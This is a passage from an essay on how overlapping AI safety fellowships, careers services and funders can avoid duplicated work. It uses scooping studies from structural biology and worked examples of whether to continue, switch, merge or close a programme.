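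In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. Losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Their papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners', which was still 44% of the pair's combined citations. Winners were not chosen at random, but they were hard to predict from the teams' reputations or experience.

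Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who greatly overestimated both the risk and the harm of being scooped. On average, they put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, compared with about 3% in the data, and they expected the loser to receive 59% fewer citations. Founders may similarly overestimate what they lose when someone else announces first, although nobody seems to have measured it.

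However, citations measure credit, and the second paper about a molecule mostly confirms the first. A 44% share of citations therefore doesn't mean the second project added nearly as much knowledge. Teams beaten at an earlier stage could still change their plans. They took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams beaten at the end, but they tended to study additional structures and write more about what the molecule does, which made their work less of a duplicate and more of a follow-up.

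Competition can also lower quality. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the same database to compare more and less important projects, with importance measured by the citations predicted from what scientists knew beforehand. The database also includes objective measures of quality, such as the finest detail the experiment could detect. Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were 60% more likely to end up in a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished them more than two months faster, but their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move a typical structure from the middle of the ranking to about the bottom quarter.

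To test whether important molecules are just harder to study, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map many kinds of structure, and who published only about 20% of their results in journals. Among these groups, importance was less strongly linked to low quality than among other groups. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the link should have been about as strong. In a separate experiment, scientists in several fields said they would work faster and make fewer checks if they thought a project was very competitive. Together, these results are good evidence that racing lowers quality, though the publicly funded groups could also differ from the rest in other ways.

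Later teams repaired most of the damage, but they usually had to run new experiments. Assuming $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, the price of roughly 19,000 to 55,000 structures. It would have been cheaper for the first team to take more time.

Unlike a second team working on the same protein, a second fellowship can train people whom the first turned away. But organisers can also rush. If two groups each want to be the first to offer a programme for AI safety managers, both may open before they have good mentors or a tested curriculum, and weak early cohorts could put employers off both programmes.

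### The second project and the fifth

A second project is often worth having when only one organisation does the work. It can serve as a backup, and it gives applicants and critics an alternative. It can also show whether an early failure came from the idea or from the people who tried it. The main exception is directories and other platforms, where a second project makes more sense if the first is failing its users and most of them would be willing to switch.

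By the fifth project, most of those benefits are already available. Another introductory course could still add a lot in a city or language that the others don't reach, and it can borrow its curriculum. An untested idea rarely needs a fifth attempt before the first four have shown results, unless the new group plans to try something quite different. A fifth research fellowship that uses the same mentors and applicants as the others would mostly repeat their set-up work.

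About 20 research fellowships already exist, so the planner with thirty places can't rely on the argument for starting a second one. Suppose she recruits eight mentors who would each supervise three or four fellows, but six of them would otherwise have done the same work at MATS or ERA. Only the other two add capacity, enough for six to eight of her thirty fellows. If none of the eight has supervised through a fellowship before, and all can do it well, she can add thirty places to the field, and the number of other programmes opening that month matters much less.

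## What should an organisation do when similar projects multiply?

An organisation that already runs a programme has different options from someone planning one. It has paid its set-up costs, and its staff, mentors and reputation may be useful for something else. Suppose the planner with thirty places goes ahead, and her first cohort finishes in spring 2027. By the summer, two more fellowships like hers have opened. She has to decide how to use four staff and $1.2 million a year from 2028.

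### A procedure in five steps

1. State the service the organisation provides and the people it serves.
2. List the programmes that offer the same people the same service, and separate those that operate from those that exist only as announcements.
3. Estimate what the field would lose if the organisation closed.
4. Compare that loss with what the same staff and money could achieve in their best other use.
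5. Choose a date and a result that would change the decision.

For step 1, the planner writes that she offers three months of supervised research, in person and in English, to people who have a technical degree but no published safety research. "Building the AI safety field" would be too broad, because every journalism course would then count as a competitor.

Six other programmes fit that description. Four have already run a cohort, and they have 200 places between them. Another has money and mentors for 40 places but hasn't opened yet, so she gives it an 80% chance of running. The sixth is only a web page advertising 60 places, and she gives it 20%. She should expect 200 + 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 244 places, while counting every announced place would give 300. She could also overcount by including closed projects whose websites are still up. Arkose, which introduced machine-learning professionals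 to AI safety, closed in 2025 but planned to leave its lists of papers and opportunities online.

For step 3, she starts from the first cohort, which added seven people to the field: five directly and two through the places her fellows gave up elsewhere. With two new rivals, she thinks 12 of the next 15 fellows to take safety jobs would do so without her, which leaves three. If the places they give up again lead to two hires, closing would mean five fewer people joining the field each year. Her programme is as good as before, but each person it adds now costs $240,000, up from about $171,000.

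Her best alternative is a programme for mid-career engineers who could soon supervise others. She would need new mentors and a new audience, so she expects it to add only two people in its first year. After that, it would add nine a year if the idea works and two a year if it doesn't.

| Plan | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the research fellowship | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Switch, and the new programme works | 2 | 9 | 9 | 20 |
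| Switch, and continue although it fails | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Switch, and return to the old fellowship when it fails | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 |

The new programme works with probability p. If she can never go back to the old fellowship, switching adds 6 + 14p people on average, which is more than 15 only if p is above 64%. If she can tell after one year whether the programme works, and can then go back, the average is 12 + 8p, and she should switch if p is above 38%.

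Going back may be hard, though. *Shutting down AI Safety Support* is about an earlier organisation that helped newcomers. One commenter blamed the closure on a lack of funding and pointed out that unpaid staff tend to move on, so a closed project doesn't easily restart. The planner could keep a small research cohort running during the trial year, but the trial would then have to be smaller.

Before the trial begins, she writes down that she will return to the research fellowship unless, by December 1, 2028, at least five of her 20 engineers are supervising someone and at least three other fellowships have asked for her graduates as mentors. Without thresholds like these, staff can explain away almost any disappointing year. When 80,000 Hours changed its strategy in 2025, it planned to look for signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as new information about AI's likely course, but it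 did not publish thresholds.

### Growing and specialising

An organisation should usually carry on, and perhaps grow, if good applicants keep missing out on places and it can recruit mentors who would not otherwise supervise anyone. MATS has both grown and specialised, opening tracks for biosecurity and for founders and field-builders in its first autumn cohort. A programme of that size can try a new track with the admissions staff and housing it already has.

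Smaller organisations may have to drop something to grow. Probably Good's *We grew ~10x last year* (2026) describes how the careers service expanded after a grant from Coefficient Giving in late 2024. The service rebuilt its advising programme almost from scratch with two new advisers and held more than 500 calls. It also tried headhunting for 11 roles and ran 18 workshops with over 380 participants. Advisers were doing this extra work on the side, so Probably Good paused the headhunting and workshops to concentrate on advising, although it thinks more ambitious versions of both are probably worth pursuing.

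Specialising is easiest when another organisation leaves a gap and says so. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. It thought AGI might plausibly arrive within a decade, and it lacked the staff to cover AI safety properly alongside everything else. It would do little or no research on careers in other areas, and it accepted that those areas would become more neglected. It suggested that someone start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security, and named Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers among the organisations already helping people outside AI.

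Probably Good now sees its breadth as what most distinguishes it from other career advisers. It talks to people who want to compare many causes, and sometimes refers them to a specialist. By its own count, it has helped more than 85 people move into impactful careers since late 2024, 17 times as many as in its previous evaluation period. But its grant came months before 80,000 Hours announced the change, so the gap can't explain all of this growth. Probably Good also says it is still developing its method for working out who would have changed careers anyway.

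80,000 Hours left a smaller gap in some services than in others. Its head of advising explained in *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising* that the team would still talk to people interested in any of its top problems, but set a higher bar for those not mainly interested in AI. The job board kept listing jobs outside AI, because adding them takes little time away from finding AI jobs. New articles on other topics stopped almost entirely, because each would have delayed one about AI. Someone hoping to fill the gap should therefore check each service separately.

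One critic wished that 80,000 Hours had moved its AI work into a new organisation and kept a smaller version of the old one, because newer groups could not quickly replace the trust and search-engine rankings it had built over 13 years. A split would have kept broad career advice available to people looking for it, but it would also have divided a staff that was already too small for the AI work.

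### When everyone moves to the same niche

The founding and field-building track at MATS is an example of an organisation moving to a stage of field-building that fewer projects serve. MATS argues that growing organisations lack managers, that there are more promising ideas than people able to lead them, and that funding is growing faster than the field's capacity to use it. Fellows spend ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4, 2026, starting something new, and some can stay for another six to twelve months.

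Their mentors include founders, chief executives and programme directors. One can offer fellows desks at BlueDot. Others are partners at Halcyon, which backs new companies and wants help matching thousands of people in its database with jobs. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* describes a stream in which fellows could start a headhunting company or set up very large prizes for work that turns out to have high impact.

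BlueDot, Constellation, Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab already help founders. In summer 2026, Manifund and Mox also organised Surplus, a three-month incubator for software start-ups. Some of these programmes serve different founders, but they need similar mentors. If every organisation responds to the same reports of a shortage, there may soon be too few founders for the programmes.

Suppose ten research fellowships each add five people a year to the field. Two organisations running a new kind of programme could each add 12 people a year, but if more joined them, the total would stay at 24. If two of the ten fellowships switch, the field gains 8 × 5 + 24 = 64 people a year, compared with 50 if none do. If five switch, it gains 49, and if all ten switch, it gains 24. The remaining fellowships would probably do better with fewer rivals, which would reduce the loss if a few too many switched,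 but not if all ten did.

An organisation considering a move should ask funders how many others have proposed the same thing, and ask itself what it has that they lack. Four of the planner's current mentors are engineers, so she has some advantage in recruiting more.

### Supplying rivals, handing over and closing

Sometimes an organisation's best response to new rivals is to sell them a service. Impact Ops, for example, runs hiring rounds for many AI safety organisations, according to a comment on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*. If the planner trained 12 new mentors and each took four fellows at other programmes, she would create 48 places, compared with the 30 she offers herself. The other programmes would need money and applicants to fill those places, so she should get commitments from them before she closes anything.

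A merger makes sense if two organisations are short of different things, or if both pay for something they could share. Suppose two fellowships each spend $300,000 a year on admissions and premises, and one of those budgets would cover both. A merger would free enough money for ten more fellows at $30,000 each. But negotiations take up staff time, and the field loses a backup if the merged organisation fails.

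Organisations can also hand one service to another organisation without merging. Open Philanthropy closed its funding programme for university groups and handed support for most AI safety groups to Kairos. Open Philanthropy prefers to move small-grant programmes elsewhere when it can, and thought Kairos had a strong team and a good record with such groups.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed with a handover in 2026. When it started in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety, but by 2026 several funders had large programmes for the same kinds of work. *Closing the LTFF* gives this as one reason for stopping. Another is that the managers had other work that seemed more valuable, such as Lightcone Commons, a new platform for distributing grants. Unusual grants, including some to individuals and companies, had also created legal risks and a lot of work for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which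 housed the fund.

The managers will oversee up to three-quarters of the remaining money, mostly through the platform's first round. The rest will go to a new Transformative AI Fund run by a different team. Lightcone Commons has also imported almost all of the old fund's applications where it had permission.

They chose not to pass on the fund's name because they thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Donors will have to judge the new team afresh. Accordingly, Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says the organisation will not rely on its evaluation of the old fund when deciding whether to use the new one. Someone taking over a fellowship can likewise inherit its curriculum and waiting list, but should not advertise the old team's results as her own.

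Arkose closed for a different reason, a shortage of money. From December 2023 to June 2025, it held one-to-one calls with 311 experienced machine-learning professionals. Of the 52% who gave feedback straight after their first call, 78% (about 126 people) said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. These first impressions are weak evidence about their later careers. Arkose applied to all the major funders of field-building and received little or no feedback. It decided to close rather than redesign its work in the hope of pleasing them.

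A commenter knew of no other organisation that did what Arkose had done, so Arkose's closure is poor evidence that demand for its service was already met. Someone with funding and a better way to reach the people it served might reasonably try again. Arkose thought the right team could succeed, and offered to talk to anyone who wanted to try.

If the planner decides to close, she should do so while she can still pay for the current cohort to finish. She can then introduce her mentors to other programmes and refer strong applicants who consent. An organisation that spends its last months on one more grant application may have no staff left to do this.

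### What programmes can share

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, dozens of AI safety and governance organisations separately followed the news, decided whether to respond, and wrote their own responses, according to Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. It reports that this lack of coordination led to duplicated work, missed opportunities and contradictory public messages. Some of the contradictions may have reflected real disagreement, which a joint statement would have hidden, but the organisations could still have shared the factual research.

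Fellowship organisers can save each other work by announcing plans early, but an announcement may deter others from pursuing an idea that the announcer later drops. To reduce that risk, an organiser could write in August that she wants to run a programme for 20 mid-career engineers, has four of the eight mentors she needs, and will confirm or withdraw by October 15. Anyone with the same idea would know whom to call and how long to wait.

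Clashing deadlines are another problem. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, by a former MATS fellow who had applied to many programmes, says a week is enough for one fellowship's second round but not for several. Spending 20 minutes on each of ten possible mentors takes more than three hours before an applicant has answered any questions. Good candidates then submit hurried work or skip the less prestigious programme. The former fellow suggests that programmes track each other's deadlines, or at least leave two weekends between announcing a round and closing it.

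If programmes stagger their deadlines, they should still agree on a common deadline for accepting offers. Otherwise a fellowship that selects early may demand an answer before its applicants have heard from other programmes. Some would accept and withdraw later.

A common application form might save less time than expected. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* reports that most fellowships asked similar questions and that the applicant mostly reused polished answers from the MATS form. Answers to mentor-specific questions and timed tests are harder to reuse. Programmes could agree to accept each other's test scores, although the applicant says most people with full marks on the MATS coding test are still rejected.

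Another proposal is a short shared form that screens out people with no realistic chance anywhere, and lets those who meet published criteria skip it. This would save applicants and programmes time, but it would also make programmes repeat each other's mistakes. Suppose three fellowships each overlook a particular good applicant half the time. The chance that all three overlook her is one in eight if they decide independently, but one in two if they share one decision. Programmes would lose fewer good applicants by sharing test results and work samples but making their own judgements.

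### What to do with a strong applicant you can't take

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares rejection letters from about 20 organisations. Nearly half recommend BlueDot, which is little help to someone who has already taken its courses. The post sorts rejected applicants into near misses, people who need more training, people who applied to the wrong track, and long shots, and suggests different advice for each group. Its companion, *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons*, recommends that every programme have at least two letters with useful next steps.

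ML4Good already has seven versions. It puts applicants who narrowly miss a place on a waiting list and invites overqualified applicants to teach. Horizon Accelerator does more for its best rejected applicants. It invites them to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington, adds them to talent lists and gives them $400 of credit to have applications reviewed.

A programme could also send applicants it narrowly rejects straight to another programme's interviews. The former MATS fellow proposes a letter of recommendation that names the applicant's strengths and weaknesses and explains why the fellowship had no place for them, so that another fellowship could spend less time on its own review. This only works if selectors trust each other, and the fellow suspects that MATS, Astra or Anthropic would have to make such letters normal before smaller programmes could rely on them.

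Selectors may not know which other programme would suit an applicant, because applicants tailor their answers to each one. Selectors also need applicants' consent to share personal data. Some application forms already ask for it, and one person who always agreed has been invited to apply for jobs as a result. Several people are already working on shared databases, so getting programmes to use one may be more important than building another.

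Referrals between similar fellowships help most when one has places it can't fill, or when an applicant fits another track better. If every fellowship is full, referring applicants who were narrowly rejected gives them more forms to complete without adding any places.

### Should the field have fewer, larger organisations?

Some people want to solve coordination problems by having larger organisations do more of the work. One proposal, addressed to effective altruists in general, is to have about 20 organisations with 50 staff each, rather than a handful of that size alongside people working alone. Larger employers can offer a manager, health insurance and a steady salary, which may attract experienced people with families. They can also move staff to another project when one fails. Supporters add that officials are more likely to meet an organisation they have heard of.

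Critics reply that large organisations have more to lose and become cautious. A researcher who had worked at one found that articles took longer to publish and that it was harder to criticise a cause from which his employer raised money. A legal problem in one project can also endanger all the organisation's other projects.

Donors also lose some influence when an organisation runs eight programmes, because a donation does little to show which of them the donor values. An organisation that runs only one knows when donors prefer a rival.

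An organiser in AI safety distinguished sharing administration from sharing a boss. Several small projects can use the same legal entity, payroll and accountants while each decides what to do. The planner could join such an arrangement and still change her programme without anyone's permission. She would share the other projects' legal risk, but a host can reduce that by putting risky projects in separate companies.

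Others have suggested that BlueDot map the whole field and look for gaps. BlueDot is well placed to do this because it sees thousands of applicants and knows many employers. But it also runs courses, makes grants and supports founders, so it would be advising on whether its own competitors are needed. A map would be more convincing if BlueDot published the underlying data so that others could draw their own conclusions.

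### Choosing a set of projects

A funder can prevent some duplication that organisations can't see. Suppose a grantmaker receives five proposals of equal cost and has money for three. Three of the proposals are for research fellowships, each of which would add eight people if it were the only one of the three she funded. Because the fellowships share mentors and applicants, funding a second would add only four more people, and a third only one. The other two proposals are a course for managers, which would add six people, and a fellowship for journalists, which would add five.

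| Projects funded | Total if rated separately | People actually added |
|---|---|---|
| Three research fellowships | 24 | 13 |
| One research fellowship, the managers' course and the journalism fellowship | 19 | 19 |

If she rates each proposal separately and funds the top three, she picks all the research fellowships and adds 13 people, whereas comparing whole sets of proposals would lead her to add 19. Many grantmakers already compare sets informally, but it is easy to forget to do so when applications arrive at different times or go to different staff.

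Some AI safety funders use a method called the S-Process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes how each evaluator specifies the value of each additional dollar to every applicant as the grant grows. Funders choose which evaluators to follow. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* explains that they then take turns giving to the best remaining option. When several funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, so none of them gains by waiting for another to pay.

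These curves show how returns diminish within one organisation, but the value of a second fellowship also depends on whether the first gets funded. An evaluator who expects both to get funded has to lower one of the curves herself, and she can only do that if she knows the fellowships share mentors.

Lightcone Commons expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to hold rounds about every three months. According to *Lightcone Commons*, evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct and the platform takes another 3%, with lower fees for large funders. At the full rate, an evaluator earns $500 for a $25,000 grant and $20,000 for a $1 million one. Ten of these small grants would earn the evaluator less than one large grant, so small projects may need a funder who pays for evaluation separately.

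### Small grants and slow results

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. The Transformative AI Fund will make grants of a similar size. EA Funds expects most to be below $150,000, because a first $25,000 can decide whether a pilot happens and many large funders don't make grants that small. A large funder can avoid the work of assessing small grants by giving a lump sum to a specialist, as Open Philanthropy did with Kairos. It then has to check that the specialist also supports groups that compete with the specialist's own programmes.

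Hiring more staff may not be enough to spend new money well. The manager who announced the old fund's closure doubts that evaluation time is the main limit, whereas Coefficient Giving describes a shortage of grantmakers. The manager would rather see the field get better at noticing ideas it has underrated. A funder who agrees might pay researchers and founders to evaluate grants part-time, as the old fund did, and hire full-time staff for the routine work.

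EA Funds expects most of its early grants to achieve little and a few great successes to make up for the rest. This is a good reason to spread money over different ideas, but it also makes the grants slow to judge. If one grant in 50 becomes a great success, there is a 67% chance that none of the first 20 will, so a good set of grants could look the same as a poor one for years. The new fund plans to publish quarterly reports, starting before the end of 2026. These could at least include earlier signs of progress, such as how many projects started and whom they served.

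Fellowships produce outcomes sooner, and a funder can pay to measure them. If the planner set aside 2% of her $1.2 million, she would have $24,000 to find out what happened to her fellows and to the applicants she narrowly rejected. The data is worth its cost if there is more than a 2% chance that it would stop a funder from spending another $1.2 million on a cohort that adds nobody to the field. One fellowship is too small for a reliable comparison, so the funder should offer to pay for the same follow-up at several.

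In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz also recommends rewarding people for good work they have already done. A funder could pay a fellowship's organisers a bonus for each additional safety career that a careful study attributes to the programme. Organisers would still need ordinary grants at the start, because few can wait two years for the money to cover stipends.

### When to stop funding copies

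A funder should stop funding similar projects when the next one, after subtracting what it takes from existing programmes, would do less good than another use of the money. In the example above, the third research fellowship adds one person, while a journalism fellowship that costs the same adds five. The funder can ask each new applicant which of its mentors have never supervised elsewhere and how many of its likely fellows other programmes have turned down. A fellowship with many such mentors and fellows may deserve money even if it looks like a copy.

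Cutting existing programmes is riskier. If she already funds all three research fellowships and drops any one of them, the field loses only one person. But the same argument applies to each of the three, and if she drops them all, the field loses 13. She should therefore withdraw from one at a time and re-estimate the value of the others before dropping another.

Two funders who don't know each other's plans may both withdraw from a programme because each expects the other to keep paying. Mowshowitz's decision to leave talent programmes largely to others was sensible as long as the others did not all reason the same way. Funders can avoid this mistake by telling each other about planned cuts, which costs less than replacing a programme that has lost its staff.

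When a funder stops supporting an organisation, it should explain why. The planner would consider another audience or a merger if she learned that the funder already supports enough research fellowships, but she would look for better mentors if she learned that the funder thinks hers aren't strong enough. A final grant with a year's notice would also let her finish the current cohort and look for other support before her staff have to leave.
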